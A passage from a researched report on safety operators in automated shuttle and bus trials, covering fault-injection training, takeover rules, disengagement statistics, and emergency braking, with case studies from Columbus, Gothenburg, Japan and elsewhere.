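A week of extra training is a substantial response, but its length does not show whether it addressed the mistake. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium distinguishes refresher training, which keeps rarely used skills fresh, from remedial training, which addresses an identified weakness. The Punggol operators needed at least some remedial training, because they had to get better at recognising when an unexpected manoeuvre is correct and at keeping the vehicle under control if they take over.

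The two trials don't show that shorter courses are better. Only the programme with the much longer course had a collision, but the vehicles, roads and drivers were different, and one collision is far too little data for judging a training programme. The comparison does show why the number of training days, which doesn't measure what operators can now do, is weak evidence of readiness.

### Faults on a closed track

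A more direct test is to make the vehicle fail and watch what the trainee does. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium calls this fault-injection training and says such evaluations should never take place on public roads.

Preparation starts with scripted scenarios on a closed course. People act as other road users, and the trainers already know how the system will respond, so the trainee learns what normal behaviour looks like. Next, the trainers introduce situations the system can't handle, or run it in a degraded state, so the trainee has to intervene. They might disable a sensor so that the vehicle fails to slow for a dummy pedestrian. For scenarios that could injure someone, companies can use a simulator, although it won't fully reproduce the feel of braking and steering.

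The exercise works best if the trainee doesn't know which run contains the fault. A trainee told to expect one will sit with a foot over the brake, whereas on the road a fault comes after many uneventful trips. The consortium recommends frequent exercises at random times, both to test responses and to make trainees more aware of their own lapses in attention. Even then, trainees on a test track know that something may happen, so they will tend to perform better there than on an ordinary trip.

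Trainers also need to record whether the trainee intervened, how much time passed between the first sign of the fault and the first effective action, and what the vehicle did next. An operator who reacts quickly but steers into a barrier should not pass.

Training exercises also need to test whether operators take over unnecessarily. An operator who grabbed the wheel at every odd movement would pass every fault-injection exercise, but might then repeat the Punggol mistake on the road. Trainers can mix in manoeuvres that look strange but are correct, such as a lane change to avoid an object that is hard to see from the driver's seat. The right response is to stay ready and leave the controls alone. Trainers need to consider the results of both kinds of test together, because teaching operators to hold back can also make them wait too long, as some of the MultiCAV drivers did.

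### How many passes are enough?

The consortium says trainees must pass, but doesn't say how many faults they should face, how many they may miss or how quickly they should respond. It leaves companies to fit their programmes to their own technology and roads. This is arguably reasonable, since a shuttle at 5 mph gives its operator far more time to respond than a bus at 40 mph. But if two companies both report that every operator passed, an outsider can't tell whether their tests were equally hard.

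An operator who often misses faults can still get a perfect score on a short test. If an operator has a probability $p$ of missing the fault in each exercise, and the exercises are independent, the chance of completing $n$ exercises without a miss is $(1-p)^n$. An operator who misses 26% of faults therefore has a 5% chance of a perfect score on 10 exercises. At the usual 95% confidence level, that score rules out only miss rates above about one in four. Ruling out miss rates above one in 20 takes 59 exercises without a miss.

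Few companies will put every recruit through 59 staged emergencies. A company with 12 operators could reach 60 exercises by giving each operator five, but the result would measure the group's average and could hide one weak operator. It would also apply only to the kinds of fault the trainers thought to include. Closed-track tests are therefore better at identifying people who are clearly not ready than at proving that someone is ready.

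### Who decides that an operator is ready?

In the trials described here, the developer of the driving system often trains the operators who guard against its failures. Fusion did so in Oxfordshire, and Pony.ai did so for ComfortDelGro. The transport research company TRL describes a similar arrangement in *Smart Mobility Living Lab Shared Research Programme* (2019), its public safety case for a trial on 5 mph roads in Greenwich, London. The developer, StreetDrone, supplied the safety drivers, trained them and signed them off as competent. TRL promised that the drivers would prove their competence before any trial activity, but did not publish the standard they had to meet.

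California's rules are binding, but they also rely on the developer's judgement. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced that the state had approved new regulations on 28 April 2026. Under California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the manufacturer must certify to the department that each test driver is competent to operate the vehicle. It may not let anyone who doesn't meet the state's requirements for test drivers operate a test vehicle, and it must file a revised application if it changes its training programme. The term "manufacturer" includes a company that adds a driving system to somebody else's vehicle. The rules define a driver's seat as any sitting or standing position from which a person can drive, so they can cover a standing shuttle attendant.

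This gives the California DMV a named driver, a training programme on file and a company that has vouched for the result, so the regulator knows whom to question if the certification is false. But a company's certificate is weaker evidence than a test result that the regulator can examine.

Developers are the obvious choice to train operators because they know the system's weaknesses best. But they also want to start testing and build up time in autonomous mode, which gives them a reason to pass a doubtful candidate or discourage takeovers. An outside examiner could watch the closed-track exercises and judge whether the operator noticed the fault and brought the vehicle safely under control, without needing to understand the software.

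### Readiness can wear off

An operator who passes every test at the end of training could also have a different threshold for intervening several weeks later. The MultiCAV drivers were most cautious in the first few days, and Flower and colleagues warn that someone who trusts the system too little during selection and training may trust it too much later.

Operators learn to predict how a particular version of the software behaves, so an update can make some of their predictions wrong. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium recommends briefing crews on updates and known limitations before they go out, and periodically testing their knowledge of the current hardware and software. Refresher courses should include closed-track practice of skills that operators rarely use on the road, including responses to injected faults. The consortium sets no interval for these refreshers, but it recommends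 reviewing the training programme and its tests at least once a year.

Between tests, a company can learn from the operators' daily work. The consortium recommends using a system to monitor their alertness and where they are looking, and recording every unplanned intervention and its outcome. The UK government recommends that trial vehicles record the time of each intervention, the braking and steering commands, and sensor data about nearby road users, at least 10 times a second. With these records, a company can often estimate when a hazard became detectable and how long the operator took to respond. It could then check whether operators start waiting longer as they gain experience, which it can't reliably learn from interviews.

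BSI's *Assuring the operational safety of automated vehicle testing and trials* (2026), a specification for safety cases, makes operator readiness part of the case for running a trial. It covers how a company assures that operators can override the system when necessary, whether in an emergency or as a precaution, so that the trial can rely on those overrides as a safety measure. Training hours alone can't show that operators can do this. Repeated tests with unannounced faults and harmless surprises would be better evidence, especially alongside records of how the same operators respond on the road.

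## When should the operator take manual control?

Training can teach an operator to notice a fault and take control smoothly, but it doesn't settle how sure the operator should be before acting, which depends on the reason for the takeover. If the system isn't cleared for a particular junction, the company has already decided that a person will drive through it. If a shuttle starts drifting towards the kerb for no visible reason, the operator has a second or two to decide and could be wrong whether they take over or wait.

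### Five triggers for a takeover

| Trigger | Example | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | The system isn't cleared for a junction, so the operator drives through it on every trip | The company, before the trip |
| Operating limits reached | Roadworks, heavy rain or a van blocking the lane | The operator, using limits the company has set |
| Requested by the system | A sensor fails and an alarm sounds | The system detects the problem; the operator responds |
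| Precautionary | The shuttle drifts towards the kerb with nobody nearby | The operator, on a suspicion |
| Corrective | The shuttle keeps its speed as someone steps onto a crossing | The operator, with very little time |

A company can prepare best for a planned takeover because it knows in advance where the vehicle will need help. In 2017 the institute Salzburg Research ran Austria's first trial of a self-driving shuttle on a public road, in the village of Koppl. The shuttle, made by Navya, could not handle left turns on a priority road by itself. It stopped at a programmed point, and the operator sent it on when the road was clear, a decision the system could not make reliably. This was slightly less than a takeover, because the system still did the steering.

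The Koppl shuttle also stopped behind any parked vehicle in its path, and the operator then drove around it manually. The operator can usually take over without hurrying in these cases because the shuttle has already stopped. A permanent change to the road is a bigger problem. On Treasure Island in San Francisco, a new street layout ended a shuttle pilot early in December 2023. According to the Treasure Island Mobility Management Agency's *The Loop Final Evaluation Report* (2024), staff considered re-mapping the route but gave up because of the cost and delay.

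A system can request a takeover only for a problem it detects. *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests* (Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a Volkswagen van running open-source driving software. It counts only the interventions that people started, because the system could not detect when it was outside its limits.

Precautionary and corrective takeovers can have the same cause. Pokorny, Skender and Bjørnskau (2021), of Norway's Institute of Transport Economics (TØI), watched several hundred hours of video from shuttle trials. In *How automated shuttles handle regular urban traffic?*, they report a few cases in which a shuttle failed to give way to a pedestrian on a zebra crossing. An operator who brakes while the shuttle is still well short of the crossing is taking a precaution. If the operator waits another second or two, the takeover becomes corrective, and the shuttle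 has less room to stop.

Published statistics often use other categories. According to *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021), studies of California's records sort disengagements into automatic, manual and planned, where "planned" means that the company deliberately injected a fault as a test. Seegert and colleagues exclude planned exits, so a junction that an operator always drives manually would not appear in their count.

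### What the written rules require

The UK government revised its code of practice on 24 June 2026 to simplify and clarify the requirements for safety drivers, according to the update history of the Department for Transport's *Trialling automated vehicle technologies in public* (2019). A company planning a trial needs to work from the revised edition. The rules in the previous edition, from November 2023, were general.

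Under the 2023 edition of the UK government's code, the operator had to be ready to override the system "if necessary", even if the system had not requested a takeover. The government expected operators to anticipate the need to intervene, and companies to teach them which situations might call for it. The code listed no cues and set no threshold for intervening, so each company had to work out what "necessary" meant on its own route. A single threshold would have made little sense because the code covered everything from slow pods to lorries.

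The 2023 edition said more clearly that the operator had to make sure the vehicle obeyed traffic law, in both manual and automated mode. The operator therefore had a reason to intervene if a shuttle was about to pass a red light on an empty road, even though nobody was in danger.

TRL's safety case for the Greenwich trial required the team to pause the trial if the vehicle went beyond its operating limits, then check the conditions against the requirements. The safety driver, the software engineer in the back seat and the steward in the front passenger seat could all decide to suspend or abort a session, using criteria that TRL had set in advance. TRL did not list those criteria in the public version, so residents could not tell whether they covered, for example, a van that wandered in its lane.

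*Towards a uniform process model for deploying and operating autonomous shuttles* (Rehrl, Piribauer and colleagues, 2020) offers a model procedure based partly on that of the French manufacturer EasyMile. Under this procedure, the operator takes manual control if the shuttle "exceeds its capabilities". Operation stops immediately if a sensor malfunctions, or if the weather or other conditions no longer allow safe running. An operator can check the weather and read a fault message, but will find it much harder to tell that a shuttle has exceeded its capabilities before it makes a mistake.

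Austria's regulation at the time of the Koppl trial simply required the operator to press the emergency button immediately in a critical situation. This rule is easy to remember and makes clear which control to use, but it doesn't cover the moments before a situation becomes critical.

These rules would lead to different responses if a shuttle drifted towards the kerb with nobody nearby. In Oxfordshire, MultiCAV's trainer told drivers to take control whenever they were in doubt, so a driver there should have taken over. The Austrian regulation would not yet have required the operator to act. Britain's 2023 code and Hong Kong's current licence conditions would require the operator to judge whether intervening was necessary. An attendant on Navya's Las Vegas shuttle could have pressed a stop button, but the company did not intend manual mode for emergencies.

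Only the MultiCAV instruction clearly tells operators to take control when they suspect a problem. The others mostly leave precautionary takeovers to the operator's judgement, and different operators will have different thresholds.

### The case for acting early

Operators can't see what the software has detected, and while they wait for better evidence, the vehicle uses up the distance they would need to stop. An unnecessary takeover usually wastes a few seconds and loses some data, but a late one can injure somebody. It is reasonable to accept many unnecessary takeovers to avoid one late one.

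Two kinds of failure in the German van test show why the operator should not wait to take control. The link between the software and the vehicle failed twice while the van was steering, and the van immediately lost control and nearly hit the edge of the road. On another run, the system's estimate of its own position drifted by about two metres on a highway. The error lasted for the rest of the ride, so waiting for the van to correct itself would not have helped.

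Older evidence from cars also supports taking over when in doubt. In simulations by Google and Waymo, about one in five of the manual disengagements they reported would have ended in a collision if the operator hadn't taken over, according to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021). If an operator can't tell which one of five takeovers will prevent a collision, making all five seems worthwhile. The true proportion may be lower, though, because some manufacturers don't report the takeovers they consider unnecessary.

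### The case for waiting

A takeover also carries risks. If a shuttle is halfway through a lane change to avoid an object, an operator who grabs the wheel has a vehicle at an angle between two lanes, doesn't know why it moved, and may steer back towards the object. The January collision in Punggol followed a takeover during a manoeuvre that was probably safe.

Even a real fault can correct itself. Seegert and colleagues have a separate category for takeovers in which the van was misbehaving but would probably have recovered. The MultiCAV drivers had seen enough such recoveries to start waiting for them, although they could not be sure the vehicle would recover the next time.

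Early takeovers also make it harder to learn what the system can do. In a residential part of Ski, in Norway, operators took over whenever they saw a pedestrian ahead, because the vehicles tended to stop for people walking too close to their path. Passengers got a smoother ride, but each takeover removed a chance to see how the vehicle would have behaved. This matters a great deal if the aim is to remove the operator, which Sohjoa Last Mile's *Kongsberg Pilot report* (2022) describes as the main ambition of a trial in Kongsberg, also in Norway.

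Frequent switches between automated and manual driving may also confuse people outside the vehicle. Pokorny and colleagues point out that people who often meet a shuttle come to expect certain behaviour from it, and can misjudge it if they don't realise that a person is driving.

### Different actions need different thresholds

Much of this disagreement comes from treating every takeover as the same action. Gently slowing a shuttle from 15 km/h on a quiet street does little harm, even if the operator's suspicion turns out to be wrong, but turning the wheel during a lane change can cause a crash. A company can therefore set a low threshold for slowing down and a higher one for steering.

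The distinction works less well on a fast road, where a vehicle that slows for no visible reason may be hit from behind. It also fails in a vehicle where touching the brake switches off the automated steering, and relying on it there can be dangerous.

At the first odd movement, operators can prepare to take over by moving a foot over the brake, putting their hands close to the wheel and checking the mirrors. The trial loses no data while they do this, and they can take over faster if they need to. "If in doubt, get ready" is probably a better instruction for most surprises than "if in doubt, take over", provided that operators still act at once when a person is in the vehicle's path.

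After an early takeover, engineers need good records to work out what the vehicle would have done. The German researchers had the van's sensor data and software messages, so they could later identify the unnecessary interventions. Engineers can also use such data in counterfactual simulations to estimate what would have happened without the takeover. In Koppl, and in the US pilot that Zhong and colleagues studied, the manufacturers did not share their driving data. A company that wants operators to take over at the slightest doubt should first make sure it can get the logs.

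### How often do operators intervene?

The Koppl trial covered 341 km in 240 drives and carried 874 passengers. Forms that operators filled in after each drive showed that an operator had to supervise most manoeuvres closely enough to intervene immediately. Besides the left turns and parked vehicles, the shuttle had trouble with traffic approaching at more than 30 km/h, on a road where other vehicles drove at up to 60 km/h. Navya described the shuttle as Level 5, but the trial's researchers rated it Level 3 at best on public roads with mixed traffic, and sometimes only Level 2.

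In Norway, TØI took part in four of the 13 shuttle pilots that began between 2018 and August 2021. Pokorny and colleagues describe the reasons for takeovers but do not give a total number. Shuttles stopped abruptly for minor or invisible causes, once for a bird, and often had trouble restarting, so the operator had to drive. Sometimes a shuttle and another road user both stopped, each apparently waiting for the other, until the operator took over. Many of these takeovers got traffic moving again rather than preventing a collision.

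The Treasure Island shuttles covered 3,015 miles between August and December 2023. Attendants recorded who started each disengagement, its cause, the vehicle's speed and the other road users involved. Average speed fell every month, from 5.0 mph to 4.4 mph, and the Treasure Island Mobility Management Agency suggests that more frequent disengagements may explain this. A shuttle can therefore become slower and need more help during a trial, even as its attendants gain experience.

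North Carolina's transport department concluded from two pilots with Navya shuttles that the technology was not mature enough to become a conventional transit service, according to Government Technology's *Small AV Shuttles Not Yet Suitable for Transit Operations*. Based on the programme, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Future automated shuttle deployments should incorporate route design features* (2025) recommends reducing disengagements by choosing simpler routes and giving shuttles their own lanes.

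The most detailed recent count comes from the German van, which was a research vehicle, not a shuttle in passenger service. Over four days in September 2025, it drove 236 km on city streets, rural roads and a highway. People intervened 30 times, about once every 8 km, or every 13 minutes. Six of the 26 rides needed no intervention.

Perception failures, such as losing track of another vehicle, caused 12 of the interventions. Planning failures caused eight, mostly because the van got stuck behind parked vehicles. Hardware caused three and the position error caused one. In the other six, Seegert and colleagues found nothing wrong with the van and attributed the intervention to an over-cautious safety driver.

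Six out of 30 is 20%, but with so few events the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 39%. An expert classified each event afterwards, with access to data that the driver did not have, so an intervention classified as unnecessary may still have been a sensible decision at the time.

MultiCAV's drivers recalled fewer takeovers on their second service, roughly one every 20 to 40 minutes. The lowest rate that any company reported to California for 2019 was 76 disengagements per million miles. The van's rate works out at about 204,000 per million miles, more than 2,000 times as high.

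The gap with California is partly real, because the leading companies' systems were far better than this prototype, and partly due to different definitions. California's rules cover only certain safety-relevant disengagements, as *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explains, while the German count includes every time someone had to take over because the van was stuck behind a parked car. Ranking trials by these figures would therefore be misleading. Counts are more useful within one trial, where a company can track each type of takeover on the same route across software versions.

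### What a usable rule must specify

The rule for taking over must be based on something the operator can see, such as the shuttle not having begun to slow by a certain lamp post. An operator can't act on "the system has lost track of the bus", because only the software's logs show that. To choose the lamp post, the company can record where the shuttle normally starts braking, then check that an operator who reacts at the lamp post still has room to stop.

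Rules should also identify places where the operator may need to take over. The German interventions happened mostly at low speeds, often near traffic lights and stationary objects, so a map of past takeovers would show the operator where to be ready. The company has to update the map whenever it changes the route or the software.

The operator's preferred action needs to match the vehicle's controls. *Learning from Disengagements* (2025), a study of the remote-driving company Vay, describes cars in which the safety driver takes control by pressing the accelerator or brake or moving the steering wheel. An operator in such a car can take over by accident, for instance by steadying a hand on the wheel. The takeover rule should therefore state which input to use and what the system stops doing when the operator uses it.

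A rule card for a shuttle with a driver's seat might look like this. The entries are illustrative, and a real card would need distances based on tests of the vehicle.

| Cue | Place | Action | Return to autonomous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody is on the crossing and the shuttle has not slowed by the marked lamp post | School crossing | Brake; steer only if braking won't be enough and the way is clear | After engineers have checked the logs |
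| A wheel crosses the centre line | Two-way road | Steer back into the lane and slow down | After a check of the positioning system |
| A parked van blocks the lane | Anywhere | Let the shuttle stop, check the traffic, then drive around | Once the shuttle is back on its mapped path |
| The shuttle changes lanes for no visible reason | Road with two lanes each way | Get ready and check the mirrors; take over if it closes on a person, vehicle or kerb | If the operator took over, after reporting it at the next stop |

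No card can cover every situation, and nobody can consult a long one in an emergency. Operators need to learn the entries beforehand and have a default response for situations the card doesn't cover. On a slow shuttle, the default might be to brake smoothly whenever the operator can't explain the shuttle's movement and somebody is close enough to get hurt.

### Returning to autonomous mode

On Treasure Island, attendants switched to manual mode, moved the shuttle and re-engaged autonomous mode in one short sequence at low speed. This is fine for a parked van because the shuttle has already passed it when the system takes control again. The operator still has to line the shuttle up with its programmed route before switching back, as in the pilot that Zhong and colleagues studied.

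The same quick sequence would be a mistake if the fault were still present. When the German van's position estimate was off by two metres, the error persisted, so switching back would have returned control to a system that was still using the wrong position. Another fault, at a traffic light, disconnected the software from the vehicle until the whole system was restarted, which the crew could not do in traffic. The operator needs to know what caused the takeover before switching back, and should keep driving manually or park if the cause is unclear.

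After a precautionary takeover, the operator may not have seen a definite fault, and staying in manual mode for the rest of the day after every odd movement would make a trial almost useless. A workable compromise is for the operator to drive manually to the next stop, record the place and what prompted the takeover, and resume autonomous mode if the system reports no fault and nobody was in danger. On later trips, the operator can drive that stretch manually until engineers have looked at the logs. If the engineers find that the shuttle had detected the pedestrian and was about to brake, they can tell the operators where it normally starts braking. If it had not, operators should keep driving that stretch manually until the engineers have fixed the fault and tested the repair.

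## When does emergency braking protect people, and when does it endanger them?

Braking is a sensible default on a slow shuttle because it makes almost any collision less severe. But it can also make passengers fall, and a driver close behind may be unable to stop in time. In Columbus, Ohio, a passenger fell from her seat in 2020 when a shuttle stopped suddenly. In Gothenburg, Sweden, a tram ran into the back of an autonomous bus in 2026 after the bus braked hard. In both cases the automated driving system braked, not the operator.

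### Three ways to brake

"Emergency braking" can mean hard braking by the automated driving system, the operator pressing the brake pedal, or use of the emergency stop button. The table shows a common arrangement, but vehicles differ, so a company has to check every entry against its own vehicles.

| | System brakes hard | Operator presses the pedal | Operator presses the emergency stop |
|---|---|---|---|
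| Motor | Software cuts the drive power | Drive power drops | Usually switches off |
| Brakes | As hard as the software commands | As hard as the operator presses | At a preset strength, usually high |
| Steering | Software keeps steering | Passes to the operator if the pedal ends autonomous mode; otherwise stays with the software | Depends on the design |
| Release | Software can release the brakes if the path clears; a fault may need a reset | Operator lifts the foot, though the system may go on braking | Usually only by resetting the button and restarting |

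Only the pedal lets the operator choose how hard to brake and adjust it partway through. The button is quicker to use from a standing position and, on a shuttle like Navya's in Las Vegas, works without the operator having to change modes. But an operator who presses it by mistake may be unable to cancel the stop. If the vehicle is partway through a turn, the operator also needs to know whether it will keep following the curve as it stops.

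The system can brake hard because it has detected an obstacle or because an internal check has failed. Smart Columbus, the city programme that ran a shuttle trial in Columbus, describes such checks in *Developing a Safety Plan for Self-Driving Shuttles* (2024). Its shuttles had a "safety chain", a set of rules that must hold for the vehicle to operate safely, and they stopped whenever conditions conflicted with those rules. An operator watching the road may see nothing that warns of such a stop.

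Some vehicles have both an emergency stop button and an ordinary one, and operators can confuse them. *地域コミッティ向け事故事例紹介* (2025), a casebook from Japan's transport ministry (MLIT), describes a bus that came too close to a bus stop because somebody had set its route wrongly. The operator meant to make an emergency stop but pressed the ordinary button. The bus slowed at its normal rate and hit the kerb.

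Two other cases in the casebook involve operators who controlled only part of the driving. One operator steered around a stopped vehicle on a hill and left the accelerator to the system. Once the way ahead was clear, the system sped up, the gearbox downshifted, and the bus lurched forward. A passenger on a sideways seat near the front fell and was hurt. The other operator worked the pedals while the system steered. Part of the software failed, and the steering turned the wrong way. The vehicle should have brought itself to a safe stop, but the operator's partial control blocked that function, and the bus hit a roadside structure before the operator could correct the steering.

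No passenger was hurt by braking in any of the nine cases that MLIT describes. But the ministry knew of only eight incidents related to automated driving between 2022 and 2024, so this is weak evidence of how often braking injures people in trials.

### How hard can a bus brake before passengers fall?

Ordinary buses provide far more evidence. In the region around Tokyo, 29 of the 59 accidents in MLIT's *2022年車内事故（乗合）*, a list of accidents inside route buses, happened while the bus was braking. MLIT's figure for 2023 was 32 of 61. Most of the rest happened as the bus set off. In January 2022, a driver may well have been right to brake hard to avoid a vehicle that had pulled out in front, but six standing passengers fell and suffered minor injuries.

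Gentle braking can injure people too. In January 2023 a bus passenger in their nineties realised they had missed their stop and started walking down the bus. The driver slowed gently for a queue of traffic, and the passenger fell and was seriously injured. Most of the casualties are older people. In the Consumer Affairs Agency's *路線バスでの高齢者の転倒、骨折事故が多発!!* (2013), 213 of 273 reported cases involved somebody aged 60 or over.

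A simple calculation gives a rough idea of how much braking a standing passenger can take. Suppose someone faces forward without holding on, with a centre of mass at height $h$ and toes a distance $d$ in front of it. They begin to tip when the deceleration exceeds

$$a = g\,\frac{d}{h} \approx 9.8 \times \frac{0.13}{1.0} \approx 1.3\ \text{m/s}^2.$$

Above that, they have to take a step or grab a rail. Someone with a firm grip can withstand much stronger braking, and someone looking at a phone may fall under weaker braking if it comes on abruptly.

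A forward-facing seated passenger starts to slide when braking overcomes the friction between clothing and seat. With a coefficient of friction of 0.3 to 0.5, which is plausible for a hard seat, this happens at about 3 to 5 m/s². Bracing the feet on the floor helps. A seat belt holds a forward-facing passenger, and braking pushes a rear-facing passenger into the backrest. These estimates come from simple mechanics and don't replace tests with passengers of different ages, but they show why a stop that is harmless on a shuttle where everyone is seated can knock people over on a crowded bus.

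Gentler braking costs distance. A vehicle travelling at speed $v$ needs $v^2/2a$ to stop, not counting the time before the brakes act.

| Speed | Stop at 1.3 m/s² | Stop at 2.6 m/s² | Stop at 5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 3.0 m | 1.5 m | 0.8 m |
| 20 km/h | 11.9 m | 5.9 m | 3.1 m |
| 30 km/h | 26.7 m | 13.4 m | 6.9 m |

A shuttle travelling at 20 km/h will hit a child who steps out 6 m ahead if it brakes gently enough for all its passengers to stay on their feet. The shuttle should brake hard, even though somebody may fall. Braking that hard when nothing is in the way puts passengers at risk for no benefit.

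### The fall in Columbus

After a year-long shuttle pilot downtown, Smart Columbus launched the Linden LEAP in a residential part of the city, with two EZ10 shuttles from the French company EasyMile. On 20 February 2020, about two weeks after the service began carrying passengers, a shuttle travelling at 7.1 mph stopped suddenly. One of the two passengers on board slid off her seat onto the floor and sought medical help.

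Smart Columbus suspended both shuttles. Five days after the fall, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) stopped passenger service on all 16 EasyMile shuttles in the United States while it examined "safety issues related to both vehicle technology and operations", as Insurance Journal (2020) reported. The shuttles could still run empty, which was sensible because the known danger was to passengers.

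EasyMile traced the stop to a slight steering deviation, which it likened to a steering wheel slipping in a car. The deviation broke a rule in the safety chain, and the shuttle braked as its designers intended. In a statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive (2020), the company called this "the safest response" and added that subways and trams brake more abruptly. It also argued that its shuttles run slowly because they may have to stop suddenly, according to Automotive Fleet's *NHTSA Suspends Columbus Autonomous Vehicle Pilot*.

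Low speed helps because a passenger who slides forward can't hit anything in the cabin much faster than the shuttle was going. But the braking can still be hard. A shuttle that stops from 7.1 mph within about 1 to 1.7 m decelerates at 3 to 5 m/s², roughly the range in which a forward-facing passenger might slide off a hard seat.

Stopping at once was the safest response if the steering deviation was the start of a failure, but if it was a small wobble, the shuttle could have slowed over several metres. EasyMile responded by changing the safety chain's rules, within what it considered safe limits, so that they would cause fewer sudden stops, which partly supports the view that the deviation was a small wobble.

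The team had run 115 tests and tabletop exercises before the launch. A hard stop in an empty shuttle hurts nobody and may look like a safety feature working correctly, so a test programme has to examine what happens inside the cabin as well as on the road.

NHTSA's conditions for resuming service came in May 2020. EasyMile had to carry out a plan that covered every US site, with these changes:

- seat belts on all vehicles
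- an audio message and extra signs to warn passengers about sudden stops
- more safety training for operators, and a way to measure their performance
- an alternative handheld control for manual driving

Once the changes were in place, EasyMile could ask NHTSA to reinstate the service. Columbus also retrained its operators to watch for conditions that might trigger a stop and to act before one happened. Smart Columbus (2020) acknowledged that these measures would reduce sudden stops but not eliminate them. Seat belts are therefore the most convincing item on the list, because they work even when the shuttle brakes for no good reason, while a warning sign relies on passengers to hold on for the whole ride.

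The pandemic then disrupted the pilot, and the local company that supplied the operators closed. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation, the Linden LEAP had carried about 50 passengers in two weeks before it became a delivery service, which carried 100 boxes of food a week from July 2020 to April 2021.

### The collision in Gothenburg

Gothenburg's route 169 ran for 2.6 km through the city centre, partly on streets shared with trams. The operating company, Vy, used an e-ATAK, an electric bus from the Turkish manufacturer Karsan with a driving system from Adastec. The bus had driven the streets without passengers since March 2026. Ta Nea's *Σουηδία* (2026) reported that a sign on the back told other drivers to keep their distance because the bus might brake sharply.

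Passenger service began on 25 May and lasted about an hour. The Machine Record, a registry of incidents involving automated systems, summarises Vy's internal investigation, which the Swedish transport agency, Transportstyrelsen, released on 26 November. The bus was driving along Aschebergsgatan in autonomous mode when an amphibious tour bus approached from the other direction. The safety driver braked lightly. The tour bus then passed near the centre line, and the system braked hard, bringing the bus from 27 km/h to a stop in 2.84 seconds. A tram travelling about 12 m behind at 28 km/h hit the back of the bus at about 22 km/h.

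The impact broke glass, but nobody was seriously hurt. Some passengers went to emergency care on their own initiative for a check.

The bus's mean deceleration was

$$\frac{7.5\ \text{m/s}}{2.84\ \text{s}} \approx 2.6\ \text{m/s}^2,$$

about twice what an unsupported standing passenger can take by the estimate above, though well within what a bus can do in an emergency. Peak braking was presumably higher. The tram was following at

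$$\frac{12\ \text{m}}{7.8\ \text{m/s}} \approx 1.5\ \text{s}.$$

A 1.5-second gap gives a driver about enough time to notice that the vehicle in front is braking and begin to brake too. It leaves almost no margin if the vehicle in front can stop faster.

If the tram was 12 m behind when the hard braking began and the bus braked evenly, the bus covered about 10.7 m before it stopped, which gave the tram 22.7 m to stop in. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, the tram driver would have used 11.7 m before braking. To stop in the remaining 11 m, the tram would have had to decelerate at about 2.8 m/s², slightly harder than the bus, on steel wheels that have less grip than tyres. The tram actually slowed by only 6 km/h before the impact and still had about 60% of its kinetic energy.

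If the tram driver had reacted in the same time but braked at 1.5 m/s², which is more comfortable for passengers, the tram would have needed a gap of about 21 m to avoid the bus. Alternatively, at the actual gap of 12 m, the bus could have braked at up to about 1.4 m/s² without a collision. At that rate, the bus would have taken 20 m to stop instead of 11 m. Whether it had 20 m depends on where the tour bus was. If the tour bus stayed on its own side of the line, the autonomous bus did not need to stop.

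### Who could have prevented it?

Karsan said in a statement that the driving system had worked as designed and that the tram had not kept enough distance, according to Sustainable Bus' *Karsan autonomous bus involved in Gothenburg tram collision*. Vy's investigation also found that the tram was probably too close, but it found that the hard braking may have disrupted traffic.

The calculation supports both parts of Vy's conclusion. A tram driver who follows a bus at 1.5 seconds is relying on it not to stop abruptly. That is usually safe with a human bus driver, who can see that an oncoming vehicle will fit through and knows that a tram can't steer around an obstacle. Gothenburg's rules for bus drivers, Stadsmiljöförvaltningen's *TRI-Buss* (2024), tell them to leave trams a clear path unless signs require the tram to give way. Drivers who know this rule have another reason not to stop on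 the rails without cause.

A regulator cares less about blame than about whether the trial's safety measures work. Vy had identified this kind of traffic situation in its risk assessment. One of its most important measures was for the safety driver to take control, but the driver did not do so, according to magyarbusz.info's *Swedish Transport Authority Halts Gothenburg Autonomous Bus Project* (2026). The driver pressed the brake lightly, which slowed the bus but left the automated system in control, so the system could still brake hard a moment later.

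The driver saw the tour bus coming and slowed down, which would have been good driving in an ordinary bus, so it would be harsh to treat this simply as the driver's mistake. To do better, the driver had to predict that the software would overreact to a vehicle that was going to pass. Vy could have removed the need for that prediction with a planned takeover, by telling drivers to switch to manual mode whenever a wide vehicle approached on that stretch with a tram behind.

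Transportstyrelsen revoked the permit. It had already found problems with how the bus behaved in some situations and with the safety driver's ability to intervene, and the collision convinced the agency that Vy's modifications had not solved them. Västtrafik, the region's public transport organiser, later gave up the pilot. Its project leader, Per Nyrenius, concluded that traffic in central Gothenburg is too complex for the current technology, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Göteborg gir opp selvkjørende buss*.

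According to electrive's *Autonomous e-bus by Karsan collides with tram in Gothenburg* (2026), the same model has run in Stavanger, Norway, since 2022, and the Norwegian road authority had recently approved it to operate there without a safety driver. A braking response acceptable on one route can evidently be dangerous on another, for example where a tram is following closely.

A rear-end collision doesn't prove that the vehicle in front was wrong to stop. In another of the Japanese cases, an automated vehicle turning left at a junction detected a pedestrian and stopped. A route bus behind it, whose driver was preparing to overtake, hit the vehicle and broke its rear window. MLIT suggests telling other drivers, including local bus drivers, that automated vehicles may behave differently from human drivers. This is worth doing, but the Gothenburg bus carried a written warning like this and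 the tram still followed too closely. The Las Vegas shuttle was also in danger while stationary, though from a truck in front of it.

### When to stop, slow or steer

A hard stop is the right choice when a person or vehicle is in the path and gentler braking would not prevent a collision. This is true even with a tram close behind, because the structure of the bus gives its occupants some protection and a pedestrian has none.

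Failing to brake can be just as harmful as braking too much. On 29 August 2025, a bus on trial in Hachioji, in western Tokyo, was travelling at about 20 km/h with 15 people on board when it swerved left and hit a roadside tree at about 10 km/h. Three people suffered minor injuries. Tokyo Metropolitan Government's *八王子市（高尾地区）における自動運転バスの衝突事故* (2025) attributes the crash to a design flaw that made the software steer towards an outdated position. The collision avoidance function did not act. Because the bus was leaving the road, a hard stop would have been justified even if it had bruised a few passengers.

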